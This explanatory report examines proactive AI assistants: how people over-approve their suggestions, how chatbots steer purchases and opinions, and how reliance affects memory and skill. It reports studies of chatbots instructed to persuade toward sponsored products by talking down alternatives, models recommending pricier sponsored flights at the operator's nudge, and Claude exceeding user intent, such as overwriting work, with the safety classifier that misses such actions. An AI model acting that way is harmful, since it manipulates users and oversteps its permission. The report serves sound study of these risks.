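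Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study of how well people check an assistant's suggestions. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Tiredness could also have contributed.

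Permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome these results. It was about to replace most of the prompts with automated review, and it says business users of the new mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, which tends to make people check poorly, so programmers may well take more care with their own projects.

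A draft email is also much easier to judge than a line of code. Someone who would approve a dangerous command might still notice that a reply to a client would make them miss a school concert. The experiment seems most relevant to prompts that ordinary users can't easily interpret, such as a request for access to notifications.

### What a morning brief leaves out

The recent experiments all measured how people respond to advice, so they can't show how often people make omission errors, in which they miss something because no advice appears.

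Suppose a user receives 60 important messages in a month, and the assistant's morning brief includes 57 of them. A user who also skims the inbox might find 2 of the 3 it left out, but one who has stopped opening the inbox would miss all 3.

The user who reads only the brief may still be better off if they used to overlook five or six messages a month, but they will probably overlook different ones. A tired person misses messages more or less at random and may well notice a colleague's second reminder, whereas software that doesn't recognize that colleague's polite hints as requests is likely to miss the second one too. Beck and colleagues cite research by Fort and Sagot, who found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels than when they worked alone.

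Alberdi et al. (2009) look at omission errors with alerting systems in healthcare and elsewhere. They argue that the word "over-reliance" can lead people to the wrong remedy. Several mechanisms produce these errors, and training addresses only some of them. A user who knows that the brief is imperfect can still miss the request for budget figures, because nothing reminds them to look for it.

Spot checks by individual users wouldn't find much. Someone who read the whole inbox one day in five would find a message the brief had wrongly left out only about once every seven weeks, too rarely to tell whether the brief is getting worse. It would help more if the brief ended with the subject lines of everything it left out. On a day with forty messages, that would be 37 lines, which most people could scan in about a minute.

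### Testing the remedies

If people who answer first are better at resisting bad advice, an assistant could ask for the user's view before showing its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians and a customized GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. With conventional resources alone, clinicians scored 75%. The three-point difference could easily be chance, but the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

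Deciding first therefore brought no benefit, probably because the AI, which scored 87% by itself, was usually right. The result might be different with an AI that made more mistakes. Unexpectedly, the AI also tended to agree with whatever the clinicians had told it. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An assistant that already knows what its user thinks may be a poor source of second opinions.

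Having users decide before they see the assistant's suggestion also defeats much of the purpose of everyday suggestions. A user who has to work out a new time for the client's call before seeing the assistant's proposal might as well write the reply. Deciding first makes more sense for the few decisions a month that involve a contract or a lot of money.

A less demanding remedy is for the assistant to show its confidence in each suggestion. Suppose it marks 20 of the month's 200 suggestions as doubtful, and 7 of the 10 wrong ones are among them. At the same catch rates as before (80% for careful reading and 30% for skimming), a user who reads those 20 carefully and skims the rest would catch an average of 6.5 errors. That is close to the 8 they would catch by reading everything carefully, and it takes 10 extra minutes a month instead of 100. But if the assistant is overconfident and only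 2 of the wrong suggestions are among the 20, the user would catch an average of only 4.

People also have to pay attention to the label. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, some advice was labelled as coming from an extensively tested source and some from a source still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of the well-tested advice and 4.6% of the rest. For the public the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the label made practically no difference. The labels described the source in general, and a warning about a specific suggestion might work better. Longer explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

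Showing fewer prompts should slow habituation, but it can't be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Showing fewer prompts also requires a way to decide which ones to leave out.

Anthropic now uses software for this check. In its "auto mode", a classifier reviews each risky action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, and the same classifier approves Claude Duet's actions.

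A human check behind the classifier would have helped very little in this experiment. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (about 5%). They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so they were especially bad at catching the ones the classifier missed.

In an earlier test, the classifier did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite it. A personal assistant could make the same mistake if its user said "sort out my subscriptions" and it cancelled one they wanted to keep. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review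 Claude's high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

Automated review is better suited to preventing disasters than to catching ordinary bad suggestions. For example, an assistant might suggest a reply offering a client a meeting at ten on Friday, when the user will be on a plane. The reply isn't destructive or suspicious, so a reviewer would need to check the calendar to spot the problem. If the flight was missing from the calendar, the reviewer would make the same mistake as the assistant.

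Training is the traditional remedy for automation bias, and the EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of the bias. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. There was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which organizations test whether their staff rely too much on AI. An assistant could do this by adding four deliberately wrong suggestions a month that have no effect if approved. After three months, a user who catches 80% of errors would catch about 10 of the 12, and one who catches 30% only about 4. That is enough to tell them apart, which approval rates can't do. The drills might also keep people alert by making errors more common. But few people would pay for an assistant that misleads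 them on purpose, so employers are more likely to try this than individual users.

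## Whether suggestions change what people decide

An accurate suggestion can still change what the user does, and careful reading is less help against this than against a wrong date or an inflated price. An assistant can influence the user by choosing which options to mention, filling in an answer that stands unless the user changes it, wording the options a certain way, or picking when to ask.

### Setting the agenda

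Suppose a user tells a friend that the washing machine is leaking. The assistant finds two well-reviewed replacements at about $600 and compares them fairly. The user picks the better machine, but would have chosen a $90 repair if the assistant had mentioned one.

Zac and Gal tested how chatbots affect real purchases. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some people used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items. People with a chatbot spent more, and the steering version raised spending by over €1 on average. Amazon users rated the chatbot group's purchases no higher, although ratings are a rough measure of quality and a more expensive T-shirt may last longer.

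Zac and Gal think this happened partly because people saw different products. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands. Nobody had instructed the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to raise spending, so a shortlist can apparently cost users money without anyone intending it.

Shop labels can also affect which products an assistant shortlists. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI models that shop on a user's behalf. In one set of results, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds that the model would choose a product by about nine, while a "Sponsored" tag cut them by a fifth. When the researchers told the model to ignore position and put price first, the badge raised the odds by only a third. A user who gives such an instruction once could therefore see quite different products from then on.

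An assistant's questions can also narrow the choice, for example if it asks about colour and delivery but never about budget. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this only in simulations, so it can't show how real shoppers would respond.

### Supplying a default

A client asks to talk, and the assistant drafts an invitation to a one-hour meeting. Half an hour would be enough, and the user could change the length with one tap. But an hour looks reasonable, so the user sends the invitation unchanged.

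A 2019 meta-analysis of defaults by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise pick an option, that effect would raise the share to about 75%. Results varied widely, and defaults worked better in consumer choices and when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. People would probably take a finished invitation from an assistant that is usually right as a recommendation.

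These averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for missing studies and got 0.04, which would raise a 50% share to only about 52%. After the correction, the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. The average could also be near zero even if some nudges work well, because many others do nothing.

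Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos largely avoided the problem by obtaining the records of every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Few of the 126 trials changed a default, so the 1.4-point average applies better to letters and reminders than to invitations that are already filled in.

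So a finished draft probably influences people more than a plain notice, but nobody knows how much more. None of these studies tested an assistant that prepares several defaults a day for the same person. That person might come to trust the defaults more, or become more inclined to change them.

### Wording the options

An assistant can describe the same gym renewal as "Keep your $30 monthly rate" or "Pay $360 for another year." Both are accurate, but the first makes renewing sound like a saving.

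The strongest evidence on wording comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American readers of ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models.

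| How the software promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade, and people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
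| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasive descriptions of the sponsored books had a large effect on what people chose, while moving those books to the front had little. The chatbots wrote longer, warmer descriptions of sponsored books and added caveats to the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives or barely described them. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. The chatbots often embellished but rarely made things up, so a reader checking for false statements would have missed most of the persuasion.

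The warning and labels had no clear effect on what people chose, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 179 people that also compared undisclosed and labelled ads in chatbot answers. As its title suggests, people are poor at spotting undisclosed ads.

Participants may have been easy to sway because many seemed to care little which book they got. When they were later offered a dollar in place of their book, roughly two thirds took it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The same tactics might have much less effect on someone spending $600 on a washing machine. But the design could also understate the effect, because a real advertiser would promote books to the people most likely to want them.

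### Writing with suggestions

Unlike product descriptions, drafted emails contain words that users send as their own. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes an early experiment in which Kenneth Arnold and colleagues found that people wrote more positive reviews when their predictive text leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative. In a later experiment by Arnold and colleagues, people who captioned pictures with predictive text wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the software hadn't predicted.

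Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Their stated opinions in a survey afterwards had also shifted, so they hadn't simply accepted whatever text was quickest to finish.

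Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

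The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading a set of prepared arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people persuading themselves by writing the biased view. This is plausible, but it doesn't quite fit their finding that people shifted even when they hadn't accepted the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for both findings. Writers with an assistant spend less time searching their own memory for ideas and more time judging and developing the assistant's, so someone who rejects every suggested sentence can still end up writing about the assistant's topic.

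In these opinion experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured attitudes soon after the task. Suggested replies to routine emails, such as one about Thursday's call, are also unlikely to change users' political views. The results seem more relevant to emails in which users are still deciding something, such as whether to support a colleague's proposal.

### Timing and personal data

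An offer to order a takeaway is more tempting at half past six, when the user is hungry, than just after lunch. In a study published in 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among those due to receive it late in the afternoon, 78% chose an unhealthy snack when asked late in the afternoon, compared with 56% when asked just after lunch. The snacks and delivery time were the same, so the difference came from how hungry people were when they chose.

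Someone with access to a person's calendar and messages could find such moments fairly easily. The makers are interested in this. Time reported that Meta's instructions for Muse include an example note about the hour when a user responds best to nudges. The instructions also tell Muse to adapt how it talks and pick up on inside jokes so that the relationship feels continuous. This may simply make Muse more pleasant to use, but people may also find it harder to turn down a suggestion from something that feels like a friend.

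Personal data could also make an assistant's arguments more persuasive, though two large studies appear to disagree on this. In an experiment published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people each had a short online debate with a person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with its side afterwards were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human.

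The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported much smaller benefits from personalization. They had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Telling models to fill their replies with facts and evidence had a larger effect, as did training them to be persuasive, but the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

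The second result deserves more weight on politics because the debate study's estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%, and Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants. But neither study gave a model access to anyone's inbox or tested the timing of suggestions. Persuading a tired person to order dinner also doesn't require changing a deeply held view. In the book experiment, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had related it to what they had said about themselves. Personal data may therefore help more with choosing what to suggest, and when, than with winning arguments.

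### Whose interest the suggestion serves

A suggestion that influences the user is less worrying if it serves the user's interests, but these can conflict with the interests of the assistant's maker. In the example of the leaking washing machine, if shops pay the assistant's maker 4% of each sale, it earns $24 when the user buys a $600 replacement and probably nothing when a local engineer does a $90 repair.

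The 4% rate is the one OpenAI introduced in early 2026 for purchases made inside ChatGPT (Mass Market Retailers, *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales*). Meta now plans to charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more money per user than the company's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

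Meta says Muse contains no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Meta has also promised to keep users' data from its advertising system, but neither statement covers commissions. Commissions could encourage purchases over repairs and give Meta a reason to favour the shops that paid most.

OpenAI has a large advertising business, but it doesn't show ads to people who use dots. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, neither of which includes dots. OpenAI labels the ads, places them below the answer, and ranks them partly by relevance and partly by advertisers' bids. Unless users turn personalization off, past chats and memories can also affect which ads they see. Advertisers don't get the conversations, and OpenAI says they can't influence ChatGPT's answers.

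ChatGPT's ad system works out what a person wants over several turns of conversation, then holds an auction to choose an ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). By the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by October over 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking on an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced them in September).

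Other makers take different positions on advertising. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared official policies as of May. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads and unrequested product placements. Microsoft placed ads below Copilot's answers and used the whole conversation to choose them. Google showed ads around its AI search summaries, but Qiu and Mei found no official description of paid advertising in the Gemini app.

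In the book experiment, instructing a chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect than putting sponsored books first, which suggests that it is worth keeping ads separate from answers. AI models also tend to follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company running the chatbot gently nudged them to.

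The same paper found that adding a short request to the prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's models. People who receive suggestions without asking don't write a prompt, so they would have to give the assistant a standing instruction and hope it applied it every time.

At work, a suggestion may serve the employer. If a company's assistant proposes the cheapest flight because the travel policy requires it, the employee can know the rule, and the company is paying. It would be more troubling if an employer quietly set the assistant to offer a worker's early evenings first whenever colleagues wanted a meeting. The worker would have to decline each request to keep those evenings free.

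### Suggestions that serve the user

Supporters can reply that people's unaided choices aren't always the ones they want to make. One reason is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is pleasant now. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers who could change their snack just before eating it chose unhealthy ones far more often than they had a week earlier. An assistant that reminded them of their original choice would be influencing them, but toward their own plan.

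Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested something similar with pensions in a 2004 paper. Employees who didn't want to save more immediately were offered a plan that would put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Of those offered the plan, 78% joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. Employees weren't randomly assigned to the plan, so some of them might have saved more anyway. Those who joined had agreed to the plan in advance, which makes it a better model for an assistant than software that decides by itself which of the user's wishes is wiser.

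Suggestions can also widen the range of options people consider. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, had 16 people write for a week with AI helpers that offered ideas unasked. The participants ignored many suggestions but used others to find new ideas or check their own work. They found the helpers less intrusive when the suggestions were not worded as directions. For the washing machine, an assistant might ask "have you looked into a repair?" instead of presenting a $600 replacement. The study was small, and its participants had decided what each helper should do, which most users of Muse or dots have not.

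An assistant that finds the right product may not save its user money. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) uses an economic model to show that firms may change their prices once AI helps people find better matches, and that these price changes can cancel out shoppers' gains. The result is only theoretical, but it is a reason to be cautious about adding up the savings from individual suggestions.

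### Telling influence from manipulation

Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence by comparing what happens with and without a commercial intervention:

influence = P(chosen with the intervention) − P(chosen without it)

In the book experiment, instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the chance that people chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. A large influence isn't necessarily bad. A reminder about a dentist appointment may also change what many people do, and nearly all of them would be glad of it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is hidden and deliberately exploits a weakness.

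A test could first check whether the maker's interests affect the assistant's suggestions. Testers could run the same 1,000 requests twice, once with the maker's commissions and once without. If the assistant recommended replacing the washing machine 600 times with commissions and 400 times without, the commissions would account for the 200 extra recommendations, since users' needs were the same both times.

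The second step is to test whether the influence depends on concealment. Before they decide, a random half of users would learn that the assistant had left out the repair because the maker earned nothing from it. The influence probably depends on concealment if far fewer of these users than the others buy the machine, but not if just as many do. To check whether the assistant exploits people's weaknesses, the testers could send the same suggestion at random times and let people cancel free of charge the next morning. It is a warning sign if people often buy at eleven at night and cancel at breakfast, especially if the assistant has learned to make the suggestion at eleven.

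The disclosure has to explain what the assistant did. At the end of the study, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the software had promoted, then let them choose again between their book and a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third of the persuasion groups had first kept the book, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels. The labels had apparently not disclosed what people later minded, perhaps that the chatbot had been talking down the other books.

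Comparing a choice with what the person wanted beforehand is a safer test than asking afterwards whether they are happy with it. Someone may reject a good book out of annoyance at being tricked, and the writing experiments suggest that people can come to agree with a view because an assistant suggested it. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents on simulated websites, likewise defines commercial steering partly by whether it goes against the user's stated preferences. Users of a proactive assistant often haven't stated any, because the suggestion arrives before they have thought about the matter, so researchers would need to ask a random sample of them in advance.

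## Whether relying on an assistant weakens memory, skill and independence

Dependence on an assistant builds up over months, and the user may not notice it until the assistant is gone. Suppose an assistant stops working for a week after a year of daily use. Its user forgets a school concert and spends an hour on a reply to a client that once took ten minutes. They also miss the assistant's company. They try a rival product, but it has no information about their clients, friends or habits.

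This user has four separate problems: weaker memory for their own plans, a lost skill, an emotional attachment, and difficulty leaving a provider that holds their history. Each can occur alone. Someone may dislike their assistant and still keep it because switching would be so much work.

### Reminders and memory for plans

The closest research is on "intention offloading", which means leaving oneself a cue to do something later, such as a phone alert or a parcel by the front door. It is a form of cognitive offloading, or using an external aid to remember or think. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) introduced a simple computer task for studying intention offloading. People drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but a few circles have special instructions, such as moving number 3 to the top. They can keep the instruction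 in mind or drag number 3 close to the top edge at the start, so that its position reminds them. The task is artificial and each delay lasts only seconds, but performance on it weakly predicted whether people would remember a real errand up to a week later.

In a harder version of the task, described in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), reminders cut the share of instructions people forgot from about 45% to about 5%. This version also tests whether people set too many reminders. They earn 10 points for each instruction they remember unaided, and fewer if they use reminders. Someone who remembers 55% unaided averages 5.5 points per instruction, so they should turn down perfect reminders worth only 5 points and accept ones worth 6.

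People tend to choose reminders even when they would earn more without them, partly because they underestimate their memory and partly because remembering takes effort. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, reduced this overuse of reminders with five practice rounds in which people predicted how much they would remember and then learned how they had done.

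A proactive assistant takes over the decision to set a reminder, so it could easily add to this excess. But it could also help people who set too few. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, adults aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memory, and the option of using reminders didn't fully make up for their forgetting. A proactive assistant could remind them even when they don't realize they need it.

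In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested reminders by asking 152 students in Portugal to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later. They randomly assigned each student to one of three methods.

| Method | Sent on time | Average times students recalled thinking about it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 37% | 5.8 |
| A reminder the student set | 84% | 3.5 |
| An email scheduled to send itself | 92% | 2.6 |

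The difference between 84% and 92% could be due to chance. Four scheduled emails failed to go out on time, possibly because of errors in the software or in how students had set it up. A sender who has stopped thinking about an email is less likely to notice such a failure.

In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) looked at what happens when a trusted reminder doesn't come. They had 320 students memorize word pairs such as DUNE and MANOR. Later, while sorting real words from invented ones, the students had to press the space bar whenever they saw DUNE and then type MANOR. In the first round, some students had the pairs on the screen as a reminder. Before the second round, the researchers promised some of these students reminders, then withheld them from about half of that group.

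The students who had counted on reminders got 15% right, compared with 29% for students who had never had any. Dupre and Ball call this difference suggestive because the statistical evidence for it is modest. They have stronger evidence that students promised reminders thought less about the word pairs during the wait, which is a likely cause. When the software asked what they were thinking about, these students mentioned the pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without reminders. Students told they had a 50% chance of getting reminders got 21% right when none came, which isn't clearly different from either of the other groups.

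Of these experiments, this one is the closest to unrequested help, because the researchers supplied the reminders. But the students already knew what they had to do and expected the reminders, whereas a proactive assistant may suggest something its user never planned.

On average, students still did better with reminders they trusted. When the reminders appeared as promised, students got 76% right. If they appeared 95% of the time, students would get about 73% right overall, far more than the 29% without any. The added failures would come when a reminder didn't appear, which could be serious if it was for a hospital appointment.

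The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's memory got worse, since students who expect a reminder have little reason to memorize the words. Gilbert and colleagues review another experiment in which using reminders had no effect on people's unaided memory shortly afterwards. They consider fears of lasting harm overstated because these are extrapolated from short experiments. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, also call such fears mainly speculative, and note that other researchers have not always been able to reproduce some findings of harm. However, short experiments can't rule out a slow decline.

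### AI help and skill

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill, a 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced software that spots possible growths during the procedure. In the three months before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. Such a fall would matter to patients because finding more adenomas reduces the risk of later cancer and death, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

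This kind of software marks suspicious spots on the screen without being asked, so this study is the closest of the skill studies to a test of a proactive assistant. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The plausible range for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the software caused the fall, the doctors may have been looking less carefully because they were used to having help, a bad habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

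In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and that difference could be chance.

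Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. In three, people mostly relied on the assistant for answers, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people put in more thought, for example by asking for explanations, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. However, people chose their own approach, and each pattern covered only a handful of them.

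The participants were also told to finish as fast as they could, which discourages learning, and they took the quiz straight afterwards. They received help only when they asked for it. The experiment tested how well people learned a new skill, so it provides little evidence about whether they lose skills they already have.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people give up more easily after losing AI help. In three experiments, a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for answers while solving a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

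| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second, they screened everyone beforehand, without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading experiment does support an effect on persistence, but it was the smallest of the three.

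In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This fits Shen and Tamkin's results, although again people chose how to use the help. Part of the gap may also come from missed practice, since the groups without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, so skipping was an easy choice for anyone annoyed at losing the AI. The session took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows over months.

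Here too, people got help only when they asked for it. A proactive assistant might do more harm, because it offers the answer before the user has tried. It might also do less harm, because much of what it offers is information the user didn't have, such as a rise in their internet bill, and noticing that themselves would give them little practice at anything else.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working programmers said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in solving hard problems independently. These are only perceptions, and people may be slow to notice that they are losing a skill while the tool still does the work.

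### Emotional attachment

An assistant that starts conversations and remembers what its user said last week can come to feel like a friend. Muse's instructions encourage a continuing relationship, and Chow reports that some older Americans use it for company. This isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem if the assistant replaces people the user would otherwise see, or if the user can't cope without it.

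The largest study of such patterns is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic. The researchers used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. They also rated emotional attachment and dependence. Mild attachment might be a pleasant routine, while their example of severe attachment is "I don't know who I am without you". Mild dependence might be a habit of checking with the AI, while severe dependence means the user can't get through the day without it.

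Severe attachment and severe dependence each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, each would appear in over 10,000 a day. These rates don't measure how many people are affected, since a very attached user may account for dozens of conversations. Signs of disempowerment were more common where attachment was stronger, but a crisis in someone's life could lead to both.

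Some users had an AI assistant write their romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and it even chose the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Yet conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. An assistant that learns from such ratings could therefore learn to encourage dependence, even if its developers don't want that.

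Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary chats, so their results don't measure the effect of an assistant that contacts the user first. They also rated each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time, so a person who seems dependent on the assistant may have been just as dependent on a friend or another source of advice before.

### Leaving a provider that holds one's history

After a year, an assistant may have stored which clients hate early calls, which bills are in dispute and which friend can't eat salt. Suppose a rival would save the user an extra 10 minutes a month, but entering all this information again would take five hours. The user would need 30 months to recover that time, so staying is reasonable even though the rival is better. If the first assistant's provider then raises the price or starts favouring certain shops, the user may stay for the same reason.

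The GDPR gives Europeans a right to obtain the data they have provided in a form that another company's software can read. European regulators say in their guidance that this right does not cover what a company has inferred from the data, and for a proactive assistant the inferences may be the most useful part. But an assistant's notes are often plain text, which a rival's language model can read. Meta lets users open the files that contain Muse's notes, so a determined user could copy them. Lock-in to an assistant may therefore prove weaker than lock-in to older software.

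Habit is another obstacle. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people who first had to use reminders tended to keep using them once they could choose, and people who first had to rely on memory tended to keep doing so. This suggests that users may find it hard to give up proactive help in general, but the habit wouldn't tie them to one company.

### The case for relying on an aid

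Supporters of offloading can accept most of these findings and still see little to worry about, because people have limited attention and remembering one thing can interfere with remembering another. Gilbert and colleagues cite experiments in which saving one list of words to a computer helped people remember the next list or do better at an unrelated task. Dupre and Ball's students also thought more about their current task when they expected a reminder. However, the freed capacity doesn't always improve performance elsewhere. In Silva and colleagues' study, students who had set a reminder or scheduled the email remembered no more of a news video shown afterwards than the other students did.

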